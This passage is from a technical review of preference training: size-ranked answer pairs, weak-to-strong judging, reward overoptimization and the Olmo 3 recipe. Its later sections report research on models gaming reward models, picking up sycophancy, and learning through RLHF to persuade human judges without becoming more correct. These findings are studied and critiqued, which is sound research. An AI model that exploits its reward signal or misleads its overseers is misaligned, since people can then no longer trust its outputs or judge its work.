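| Separate updates, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate updates, aligned and averaged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Aligned merging gained 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. Training longer on the best search pair did not close the gap, reaching only 54.1 after four passes through its data. The separate updates were less alike on search, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, against 0.46 for reasoning. The larger gain on search fits the idea that unrelated errors cancel.

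The single pairs are more relevant to whether a student can surpass its samples. The best reasoning pair came from two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with average scores of 67.2 and 55.3. Both scored below the student on all four tests, but the student still rose from 72.5 to 77.2. This 4.7-point gain is well above the one or two points that Geng and colleagues' students typically gained on tests where their sources were weaker. On search, imitation again did harm. Copying the chosen answers from one pair lowered the student's score to 48.5, while preference training on the same pair raised it to 52.9.

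However, some of the scores are much higher than others have reported for the same models. Sun and colleagues report a MATH score of 48.5 for Llama 3.2 1B, while Geng and colleagues measured 21.1. For their second student, Tülu 3 8B, Sun and colleagues report 78.2, while its developers reported 43.7. Different prompts and selections of problems can change such scores, but seldom by this much. The claim that every source was weaker than the student depends on these scores.

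Part of the gain also came from finishing answers and following the required format. Sun and colleagues examined 60 graduate-level science questions that the merged student got right and the best single-pair student got wrong. The single-pair student failed to finish or broke the required format on 35 of them, and made errors of reasoning or knowledge on the other 25.

### What each pair taught

In the search experiments, the student's habits depended strongly on the source pair. Before training, Qwen3-8B verified information in 57% of its attempts and adapted its searches to earlier results in 24%. Training on a pair of Search-R1 models raised adaptive searching to 89% but cut verification to 5%. Training on a pair of smaller Qwen3 models raised verification to 76% but cut adaptive searching to 15%. Merging the two updates produced a student that did each fairly often, at 61% and 57%.

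Both single-pair students scored higher than before, so a better average can hide the near-disappearance of a useful habit.

Sun and colleagues also checked how often the size rule was right. In about a fifth of the reasoning pairs, exactly one answer matched the answer key, and in those pairs the larger model was right about 66% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for search. The remaining pairs could not be ranked by correctness because either both answers matched the key or neither did.

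The researchers say that both answers were usually wrong in these undecided pairs, but this seems inconsistent with their own scores for the sources. The two DeepSeek models solve 84% and 70% of GSM8K problems, so most undecided pairs should have had two right answers. The check required an exact match and may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, in which case the 66% partly reflects formatting.

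Training the student to prefer answers from the 7B ZeroSearch model over those from the 3B model lowered its score on MuSiQue, one of the search tests, by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn to search using results generated by another model. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two sizes trained on results of different difficulty and came to differ in ways unrelated to skill. The drop could also be chance, because scores on this test varied by about 3 points between merged models trained with different random seeds. But SSRL, a second source family trained in a similar way, also failed, and a developer could not have predicted the failures from the models' sizes.

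### How a fixed pair gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such side effects are inherent in the method. If the same two models write every pair, any trait that is more common in one model's outputs than in the other's correlates with the label.

Suppose a share p of the chosen answers and a share q of the rejected ones contain bullet points, independently of each other. Someone who can see only the bullet points tries to guess which answer in each pair is the chosen one. If one answer has them, the guess is that one. If both or neither do, the guess is a coin toss. The guess is right with probability

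p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen answer has bullet points. The second covers pairs the guesser decides by coin toss, half of which it gets right. If 90% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, the guesser is right 80% of the time without reading the text. If bullet points are more common in rejected answers, the guesser reverses the rule, and the size of the difference still determines its accuracy.

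More data doesn't help, because every new pair has the same bias. An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one in maths and 40 points less often in coding. Guessing from bullet points which output came from the larger model would then be no better than chance across the whole data set, but right 70% of the time within each subject.

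The same formula applies to correctness. In Sun and colleagues' DeepSeek pairs, the chosen answer was right 7.7 percentage points more often than the rejected one, so correctness alone would predict the label only 54% of the time. A student trained on such pairs can reduce its training loss much more by learning a common difference in style than by learning correctness. This agrees with the ratio formula for DPO, in which the ideal student changes most where the sources differ most. Harmful habits can spread the same way, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreeing with the user does.

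Curci and colleagues' second proposition covers pairs drawn from many models. The difference p − q then varies from pair to pair and can change sign, so only its average matters. If a judge chooses on quality alone, and bullet points are unrelated to quality, the average is zero and the guesser is right half the time. A trait that accompanies quality everywhere will still predict the label after pooling, as length will if better models generally write longer answers.

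Neither proposition shows that the student ends up worse. It could learn both the bullet points and the better arithmetic, and Geng and colleagues' successful data also came from a single pair. Experiments are needed to find out whether the clue does damage.

### The October experiment

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data that the research institute Ai2 had built for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many models had written the answers, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They did this for five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

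The table shows the change in each student's average score. The first row covers four tests and the others seven.

| Student | Judged, varied answers | Single pairs, average of five | Seven of the same sources pooled | Nine sources pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
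| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The gain from judged data is credible, because two sources show that a student this small can learn from pairs. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, the page that accompanies the finished model, reports that the same stage of training raises the average on ten tests from 36.9 to 40.6. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the 1B model on five public preference data sets, and each one raised its average on a standard group of tests, by between 0.5 and 4.4 points.

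Curci and colleagues looked for the clues their propositions predict. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was longer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo pairs showed almost no difference in length and still lowered the 1B student's score, while the Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly.

To measure style, the researchers counted 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, in answers to GSM8K problems and trained a simple classifier on the counts. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one source pair and 100% for another. They don't give this figure for the judged data, which would be the most important comparison.

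Their best evidence comes from the training runs, where they measured how often the student had shifted its probabilities more towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. This figure was about 27 percentage points higher with single pairs than with judged data. The students had become good at telling the two sources apart, but their test scores barely changed.

### A partial repair

If fixed pairs are the problem, using answers from more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction-following, maths and coding tests, and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. This worked better than single pairs of models for three of the four students, but the gains were still well below those from judged data. Much of the improvement was in following instructions. The Qwen1.5 4B student, for example,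 gained 9.1 points on IFEval and lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

Diversity may not explain all of the gain, because the nine-source data also added much weaker rejected answers, from models that solve only 31% to 41% of GSM8K problems. The column that pools seven of the sources already used is the fairer test of the second proposition. Pooling them added at most 0.4 points to the single-pair average, and nothing for one student.

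In that pool, each model still appeared only on the chosen side or only on the rejected side, so its habits still revealed the label. In the nine-source data, models in the middle tier appeared on both sides. Sun and colleagues' mixed data set also kept each model on one side. Training on it gave a reasoning score of 74.9, almost exactly the average from training on its three source pairs separately. Adding sources may help less than having the same model appear on both sides.

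### Why the October result differs

The closest comparison is with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which in 2025 gained about as much from pairs of Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B as from its developers' judged data. The 1B student comes from the same family and had similar prompts, so its smaller size could explain the different result. But Curci and colleagues also tried three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the pair Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, and all three did worse than with judged data, with Qwen1.5 7B losing 3.0 points. These three were finished chat models, though, and even judged data raised their scores by only 0.5 to 1.8 points.

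Tuning explains some of the difference. The largest training steps that Curci and colleagues tried on the judged data often badly damaged students trained on single pairs. The team extended the search to steps a hundred times smaller, but some of the reported runs predate that change. Geng and colleagues reported the best of five runs for their main comparison, while Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate questions, which gives a lower estimate. The sensitivity to step size fits the theorem's narrow "sweet spot" and means that a developer can easily miss the benefit.

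The two groups also prepared their data differently. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the length limit. Geng and colleagues' students may have improved partly by learning to avoid such answers.

The judged data may also differ. *Tulu 3* found that DPO works better when some answers come from the student. If the OLMo data included such answers, replacing them all with another model's answers would put single pairs at a disadvantage. But Geng and colleagues' 7B student would have faced the same disadvantage, and it did just as well with single pairs.

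The strength of the sources is a more serious difference. In one pair, the chosen source, Gemma 2 27B, solves 81% of GSM8K problems and the rejected source, Gemma 2 9B, solves 80%, while the 1B student solves 52%. Geng and colleagues had already seen a student get worse when both answers were far above its level, possibly because training then makes good answers less likely. *Olmo 3* reports a milder problem. Newer and stronger source models brought no gain over older judged data, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become too similar in quality.

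The rejected answers in both OLMo pairs came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which is the 1B student after Ai2 finished training it. The student was therefore being trained to avoid the answers of an improved version of itself, which solves 67% of GSM8K problems. Both pairs lowered this student's score, but on average they raised the scores of the other four students in the table.

Source strength doesn't fully explain the results either. Those four students gained slightly more from the OLMo and Gemma pairs than from the Qwen3 pairs, whose rejected answers came from a much smaller model. Improving the chosen answers didn't reliably help, although Pan and colleagues' account suggests it should. Replacing Qwen3 4B with Qwen3 32B as the chosen source raised the five students' averages by only 0.1 points.

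The October study is therefore good evidence that a single source pair is a risky substitute for judged, varied data. It is much weaker evidence about whether a student can outperform the samples it trains on, because many of those samples were better than the student's own answers. Separating the explanations would require training the 1B student on the pair that worked for the 7B student (Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B), and the 7B student on the pairs that failed for the 1B student.

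## When the judge is weaker than the student

The rule of preferring the larger model's answer can't be applied when one model writes both answers. A judge then has to read them and choose, and may not understand either one.

The size rule works the same way however hard the answers are to follow, but a judge's accuracy probably drops as they get harder. A strong student may have the most to learn from those harder answers, so the size rule's success doesn't show that a weak judge would do as well.

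### Measuring what a weak judge can teach

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard experiment. A small model labels pairs for a larger student, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels serves as the ceiling. In the version for reward models, all three models rank answers but do not write them.

The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

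share recovered = (student's accuracy − judge's accuracy) / (ceiling − judge's accuracy)

For example, suppose the judge ranks 74.0% of new pairs correctly, the student 75.7% and the ceiling model 79.3%. The student has closed 1.7 of the 5.3 points between the judge and the ceiling model, or 32% of the gap. A student that copied the judge exactly would close none of it.

"Correct" here means matching the labels in the data set, which are verdicts by people or a large model. The measure also becomes erratic when the judge is nearly as good as the ceiling. In one later experiment, the judge and the ceiling were less than 0.1 points apart, so a student that beat the judge by 0.8 points recovered about 1,000% of the gap.

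Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students beat their judges in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak judges, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the student imitated moves supplied by the weak model, the share ranged from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on how close the two models were in size. Reward models usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%.

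Burns and colleagues left open the reason for this difference. For reward models, they raised the share by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without any labels. Having each model label data for a slightly larger one helped with chess but not with reward models, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train models far beyond a human judge in small steps.

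### Why a student can disagree with its judge

The student is trained only to match the judge's labels, so it isn't obvious why it should ever do better. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model already understands many tasks well from its earlier training, and the labels only need to show it which task to do. They found that larger students copied the judge's mistakes less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

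The students still copied some mistakes. When the judge was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every pair once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered for reward models, but finding the peak requires an answer key. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small neural networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects the judge's labels early on, but further training can then make the student worse.

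A judge's accuracy doesn't fully determine its value for training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that, for simple linear learners, this value depends on the part of the judge's error that remains in the student after training. A judge with scattered errors on 30% of pairs may teach the student more than a judge that always prefers the longer answer and is therefore wrong about 25%, because a preference for length is easy to learn.

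Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may make the method look better than it is. Their students had probably been trained on human discussions of many of the tasks, so they already had knowledge for the method to bring out. And a future model trained on human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make a human judge easier to copy than a small model.

### Do the gains survive a change of data?

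A student might beat its judge only on pairs like those it trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested this with three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A judge with 1 to 2 billion parameters labelled pairs from one data set, and an 8-billion-parameter student from the same model family trained on them. The researchers then tested both models on new pairs from that data set and on the other two data sets in the same group.

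The table gives the student's lead over its judge in percentage points, with the two outside tests averaged:

| Training data | Llama, same data set | Llama, other data sets | Qwen, same data set | Qwen, other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | +3.1 | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful | +3.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
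| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.9 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| RAIL | +1.0 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +1.6 |

The students beat their judges on the original data set in 9 of the 12 runs. In 18 tests on other data sets, those nine students beat their judges 17 times and tied once. Averaged over all 12 runs, the students led by 1.2 points on the original data and 2.4 points on the other data sets. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, and the tests overlap, but the students' advantage clearly persisted on the other data sets.

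The study's title sounds more pessimistic because the students' absolute accuracy did suffer. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 75.7% on that data set to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where random guessing would score 50%. It still beat its judge, which scored 53.0%, but neither would be much use.

On unfamiliar data sets, the students scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels from those data sets. Only 1.2 of those points were due to the weak judge, since replacing its labels with correct ones from the original data set would have closed the gap by that much. The other 5.2 points came from learning one group's preferences and being tested on another's. A penalty that keeps the student's internal activity close to its state before training reduced the loss due to the judge to 0.2 points.

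### Getting more out of the same labels

Hand-tuned versions of the 2023 methods still recovered little of the gap in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter student on pairs of chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, and their best method recovered 97%.

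Several of the agents' methods use information already in the student. One, which recovered 78%, combines the base model's preference between two answers with an estimate of how reliable the judge is on that kind of pair, and follows the base model where the judge seems unreliable. This method uses much more information than the judge's verdicts contain.

However, the agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see each one scored against an answer key, so they could keep whatever happened to work on that data. The best method also worked on maths and coding, but another promising one failed on coding. One of the leading methods, tried with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, improved results by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough.

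### A small judge for a large writer

All these students only rank answers, but Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a weak judge to train models that write answers. Their judge, OPT-125M, has 125 million parameters and was trained on part of a set of human-labelled pairs. It labelled the remaining pairs and agreed with the human labels on 60.6% of them. Tao and Li then used DPO to train students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the judge's labels.

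A large reward model, used to measure quality, scored these students as high as students trained on the human labels, or slightly higher. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, it chose each about half the time. Labels from bigger judges, including GPT-4, made little difference to the 1.3-billion-parameter student.

The judge agreed with human labellers only 60.6% of the time, but it erred mainly on close pairs, which helps explain the result. On the quality measure, its chosen answer scored 2.27 points higher than the rejected one when the judge agreed with the labellers, and only 0.36 points lower when it disagreed. The judge's choice scored higher in 44% of the disagreements, so some of its apparent errors were probably mistakes by the labellers.

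Another experiment makes the judge's contribution harder to assess. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter student only on pairs where the judge disagreed with people raised its score by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for all the pairs. Training on labels that contradicted human preference produced about two thirds of the full gain, so much of that gain may not come from the labels. Before DPO, the students were trained to imitate the chosen answers, which would teach an untrained model to behave like an assistant whichever answer the judge chose. Tao and Li measured the gains from before the imitation training, so their figures combine the effects of imitation and comparison.

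The student's answers also scored lower on average (4.84) than the chosen answers in its training data (5.63), though higher than the rejected ones (4.39).

For tasks with many steps, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) pairs a weak model's attempts that begin the same way and then diverge. Its theoretical analysis predicts that training on these pairs will make the student better than it was after imitation only if the pairs reveal real differences in quality.

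### True quality rises, then falls

A judge's errors can do only limited damage when the student trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. They can do more when training optimises the student against a fitted reward model, because the student will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used them to label pairs without error. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a student's answers to score well on one of the smaller models. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

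One way to optimise is to have the student write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain then follows

true gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised student and the starting one. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has disappeared.

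Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 produces a worse answer, because it takes the student to d = 3.2, where the gain is 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar formula, with α − β ln d in place of α − βd, in which the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

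Ordinary random error can't produce such a fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves, a higher score always means higher quality on average. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any rise in the score is real. A fall means the errors are unusually large among the highest-scoring answers or depend on what the answers are like. Since the labels were all correct, these errors came from fitting the small reward model, not from the judge. A judge's own systematic errors would add to them.

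Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but the reward models were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making the student bigger did not make the problem worse. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, partly because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Penalising the student for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the peak.

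### How far the comparisons reach

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. They prove that, in a simplified model, it can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in quality among the possible answers, K is how far training may move the student (the divergence itself, not its square root), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the student further can't raise the limit.

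The limit rises very slowly with more data. If p is 1 and K is large, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million allow up to 5.4σ, which is less than 40% more. Random label errors don't change the shape of the law, but they can reduce how much of the gain a student achieves. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and fitted models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

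The proof assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. Under that assumption, a student can only match the best of the compared answers, so it can never surpass all its samples. Real reward models, however, can judge new answers by their resemblance to old ones. The close fit suggests that this ability added little in the experiments, but the researchers used methods that select or reweight answers the student already gives, so the student had less opportunity to produce new ones.

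### When people are the weak judge

The reward models in these experiments learned from labels that a larger model supplied. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five readers saw which of two answers the model chose and its argument, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

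| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With one of the reward models, people became less accurate than a coin toss at judging whether outputs were correct.

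Chandna, Fluri and Carroll considerably weakened this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the original code had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model being trained did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models never saw the stories. Neither the student nor its judge could tell what was true, so training could reward little except arguments that sounded convincing.

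Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. With the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. When they used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human readers or re-run the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

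*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice and that busy people can't check a long article for every answer. That is a fair description of some weak judges, so the human results are good evidence of what can happen when a judge can't check the facts, but poor evidence that ordinary preference training misleads people to this extent.

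### Is judging easier than producing?

Optimists argue that a judge need not be able to do the task it judges. For example, people did not have to be able to do a backflip to teach a simulated robot to do one through their comparisons. Consistent with this view, Tao and Li found that labels from a model with 125 million parameters were about as useful as human labels for a student a hundred times its size, and Gao and colleagues found that a larger student exploited the same reward model no more than a smaller one did.

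But the advantage varies greatly by task. Even before reinforcement learning, Wen, Zhong and colleagues' readers were wrong on 41% to 43% of the story questions, where guessing would produce a 50% error rate. Checking an answer about a long story requires finding the relevant passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Small groups of readers with no time limit could settle the same questions well enough to provide the answer key, so the time limit explains part of the difficulty.

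The students were wrong about 31% of the programs, even though programs seem easier to check because a judge can run them. Rejecting every program without looking would have been wrong only slightly more often, about 35% of the time, based on the 35% accuracy that Chandna and colleagues measured for a similar starting model. In a pilot study, the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a program can pass those and still fail on harder cases.

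Judging an output is much easier than producing one when mistakes are obvious, as when a robot falls over. The advantage shrinks when finding mistakes means redoing the work, as it can with a wrong claim about a story or a bug in a program. Training can shrink it further, because a student that learns from a judge's verdicts stops making the mistakes the judge notices, and those that remain are harder to find. People may therefore judge the student less accurately after training than they did in tests before it.

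### Which kind of "beyond"

The reward-model experiments support the boldest meaning of "beyond their judges", that a student can improve past the point where its judge can tell better answers from worse ones. Students ranked answers more accurately than the judges that taught them in Burns and colleagues' study, in the 2026 study of changed data sets, and in the search by AI agents. The gains were usually small without help from an answer key, and much of them probably came from what the students had already learned. None of these studies used the student's rankings to train a writer and then checked whether the writing had improved beyond what the judge could recognise.

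Tao and Li's experiment is relevant to whether a student can produce better work than its judge could. Their students almost certainly write better than the judge, which has 125 million parameters, but a model a hundred times larger might do so without the judge's help. The experiment shows that a judge this weak doesn't necessarily hold back a stronger writer, but it doesn't show how much the judge's comparisons contributed.

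Gao and colleagues' results partly support only the most modest of the three meanings. Up to the peak, the student's answers are better than its average sample, but with best-of-n selection they can't be better than the best answer it wrote. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' students clearly surpassed only their own earlier ability to persuade. Chandna and colleagues' corrected run raised accuracy by 23 points, but placing it among the three meanings would require knowing how often the reward model could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

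## Released models: what the method gave Olmo 3, and what came with it

In November 2025 the research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of models it had trained partly by treating the larger model's answer as the better one in each pair. Ai2 published the training data and a saved copy of the model from each stage, so outsiders could check what preference training had done, including effects the developers had not tested for.

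Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The team trained both at 7 and 32 billion parameters, first by imitation, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. For Think's DPO stage, they took 200,000 prompts and always marked Qwen3-32B's answer as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, because few other open reasoning models were available.

Instruct learned from about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues) breaks these down into 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen3 models, ranked by model size; 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models; and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Language models wrote the earlier turns, and the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply.

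### Better sources, no better student

At first, the judged pairs worked no better than those from OLMo 2, the previous release, even though the team had switched to newer source models and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge. This was probably because both answers in most pairs were now good.

Two changes widened the gap. The team made sure that GPT-4.1 always saw some answers from weaker models, and it used the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. The table gives scores from the *Olmo 3* report for an unfinished 7B Instruct model:

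| Preference data | Average of nine tests | MATH | IFEval | BigBenchHard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 |
| Newer sources and judge | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
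| Size-ranked pairs only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Size-ranked and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

Neither change improved the chosen answers, yet together they added 2 points to the average score. This is good evidence that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters even when the chosen answers get no better.

The size-ranked pairs had their clearest advantage over the judged pairs in maths, but they made the student worse at following instructions, as measured by IFEval. Adding the judged pairs reversed most of that decline. Training on both kinds beat training on the size-ranked pairs by 2.8 points on average, but more than two thirds of this lead came from BigBenchHard, where the student scored 13 points higher with both kinds than with either alone. On the other eight tests, the lead was about 1 point.

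Pairs from just two models, ranked by model size, matched the improved judged pairs. Single source pairs did much worse in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, but training on them was very sensitive to the size of the training steps, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

### A source too strong to test the weak-data claim

The Olmo 3 team compared imitation with preference training on an unfinished 7B Olmo 3 Think model, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Training it to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. Training it to prefer those same answers to Qwen3-0.6B's raised the average to 72.9.

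Imitating Qwen3-32B harmed the student, which is odd because Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 and beat the student on all ten tests. In Geng and colleagues' 2025 experiments, imitating a stronger model had helped. The Olmo team suspects that the student had already learned from better answers. The student's earlier imitation data included over two million examples, many written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

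This result shows that comparing answers can make them useful when imitating them no longer helps. It can't show that a student learns from answers worse than its own, because half the answers came from a much better model.

Before preference training, the 32B Instruct model trailed Qwen3-32B, the main source of its chosen responses, on 16 of 19 ability tests (with Qwen3-32B in direct-answer mode). Afterwards it led on nine of those 16. Its MATH score rose from 74.4 to 86.6, against Qwen3-32B's 84.3, and its 2024 AIME score rose from 12.7 to 35.2, against 27.9. The 7B model did not pass Qwen3-32B on any of the 19 tests.

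The 32B model may have learned some of this from the judged pairs, whose 23 sources could include models better than Qwen3-32B at particular tasks. It probably also had much of the ability already, because Instruct starts from a copy of Think that has finished its imitation stage. At 7B, that copy scores 57.6 on the 2025 AIME when it reasons at length. Training it to answer directly cut the score to 7.2, and preference training then raised it to 20.4. Recovering part of an earlier skill is not good evidence that comparisons create new skills. However, Think itself did solve more AIME problems after preference training, even when it had many attempts.

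The benefit of preference training also remained after reinforcement learning, the next stage. In single runs with the 7B Think model, the average score was 71.9 when reinforcement learning came straight after imitation and 74.1 when it followed preference training. Preference training without reinforcement learning gave 72.7.

### Moving the idea into production

Studies usually vary only the preference training. In their July 2026 talk, Geng and Lambert described it as one part of a pipeline in which every part is changing at once. For example, one imitation data set produced a worse model than another but was a much better starting point for DPO, so a team that tuned each stage separately would have discarded it.

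Length caused a similar conflict. Both ways of making pairs favoured long answers, and in a fifth of the size-ranked pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered the student's maths scores, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers when reading them. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the length-limited pairs also scored higher than one trained without the limit. The team suspects concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens the 7B model could write in that stage.

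Some problems did not show up in the benchmarks. Geng and Lambert recalled models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Other models did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more in conversation, which Geng and Lambert traced to the length bias. For Think, the team removed chosen answers that mentioned another model's identity but did not filter the rejected ones, since a bad answer can still provide a useful contrast.

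The best mix of prompts was hard to predict. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores, so the team built nine mixes by hand and tested them. As the team added size-ranked pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped rising after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still improving. Geng and colleagues' theorem predicts that too much training does harm, but it doesn't predict that the best stopping point differs by skill.

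The team then chose among the trained models by their scores, the length of their answers and an informal reading of those answers. The released models' scores therefore reflect all these choices as well as the pairs. Only comparisons that change the data but keep the same student, like the one in the table, can isolate what the pairs contributed.

### Other releases

The AI company Hugging Face published nearly the same recipe in July 2025, about four months before Olmo 3. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model with a reasoning mode and a direct mode. For the reasoning mode, the developers built pairs that labelled Qwen3-32B's answers as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's. For the direct mode, they used Tülu 3's judged pairs. They trained with anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that they found more stable. Scores improved in maths, science, coding, chat and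 several languages but fell on very long texts. The developers attributed the drop mainly to an earlier training stage and recovered the lost performance by blending in a small share of an older copy of the model.

In a post on the release, also titled *Olmo 3*, Lambert wrote that his team had converged on a very similar method, and that the steady gap between the two Qwen3 models gave "way stronger gains than expected". Two teams choosing nearly the same method is some evidence that it works, but SmolLM3's training combined it with other data and a different objective, so the model's improvement doesn't show how much the size-ranked pairs added.

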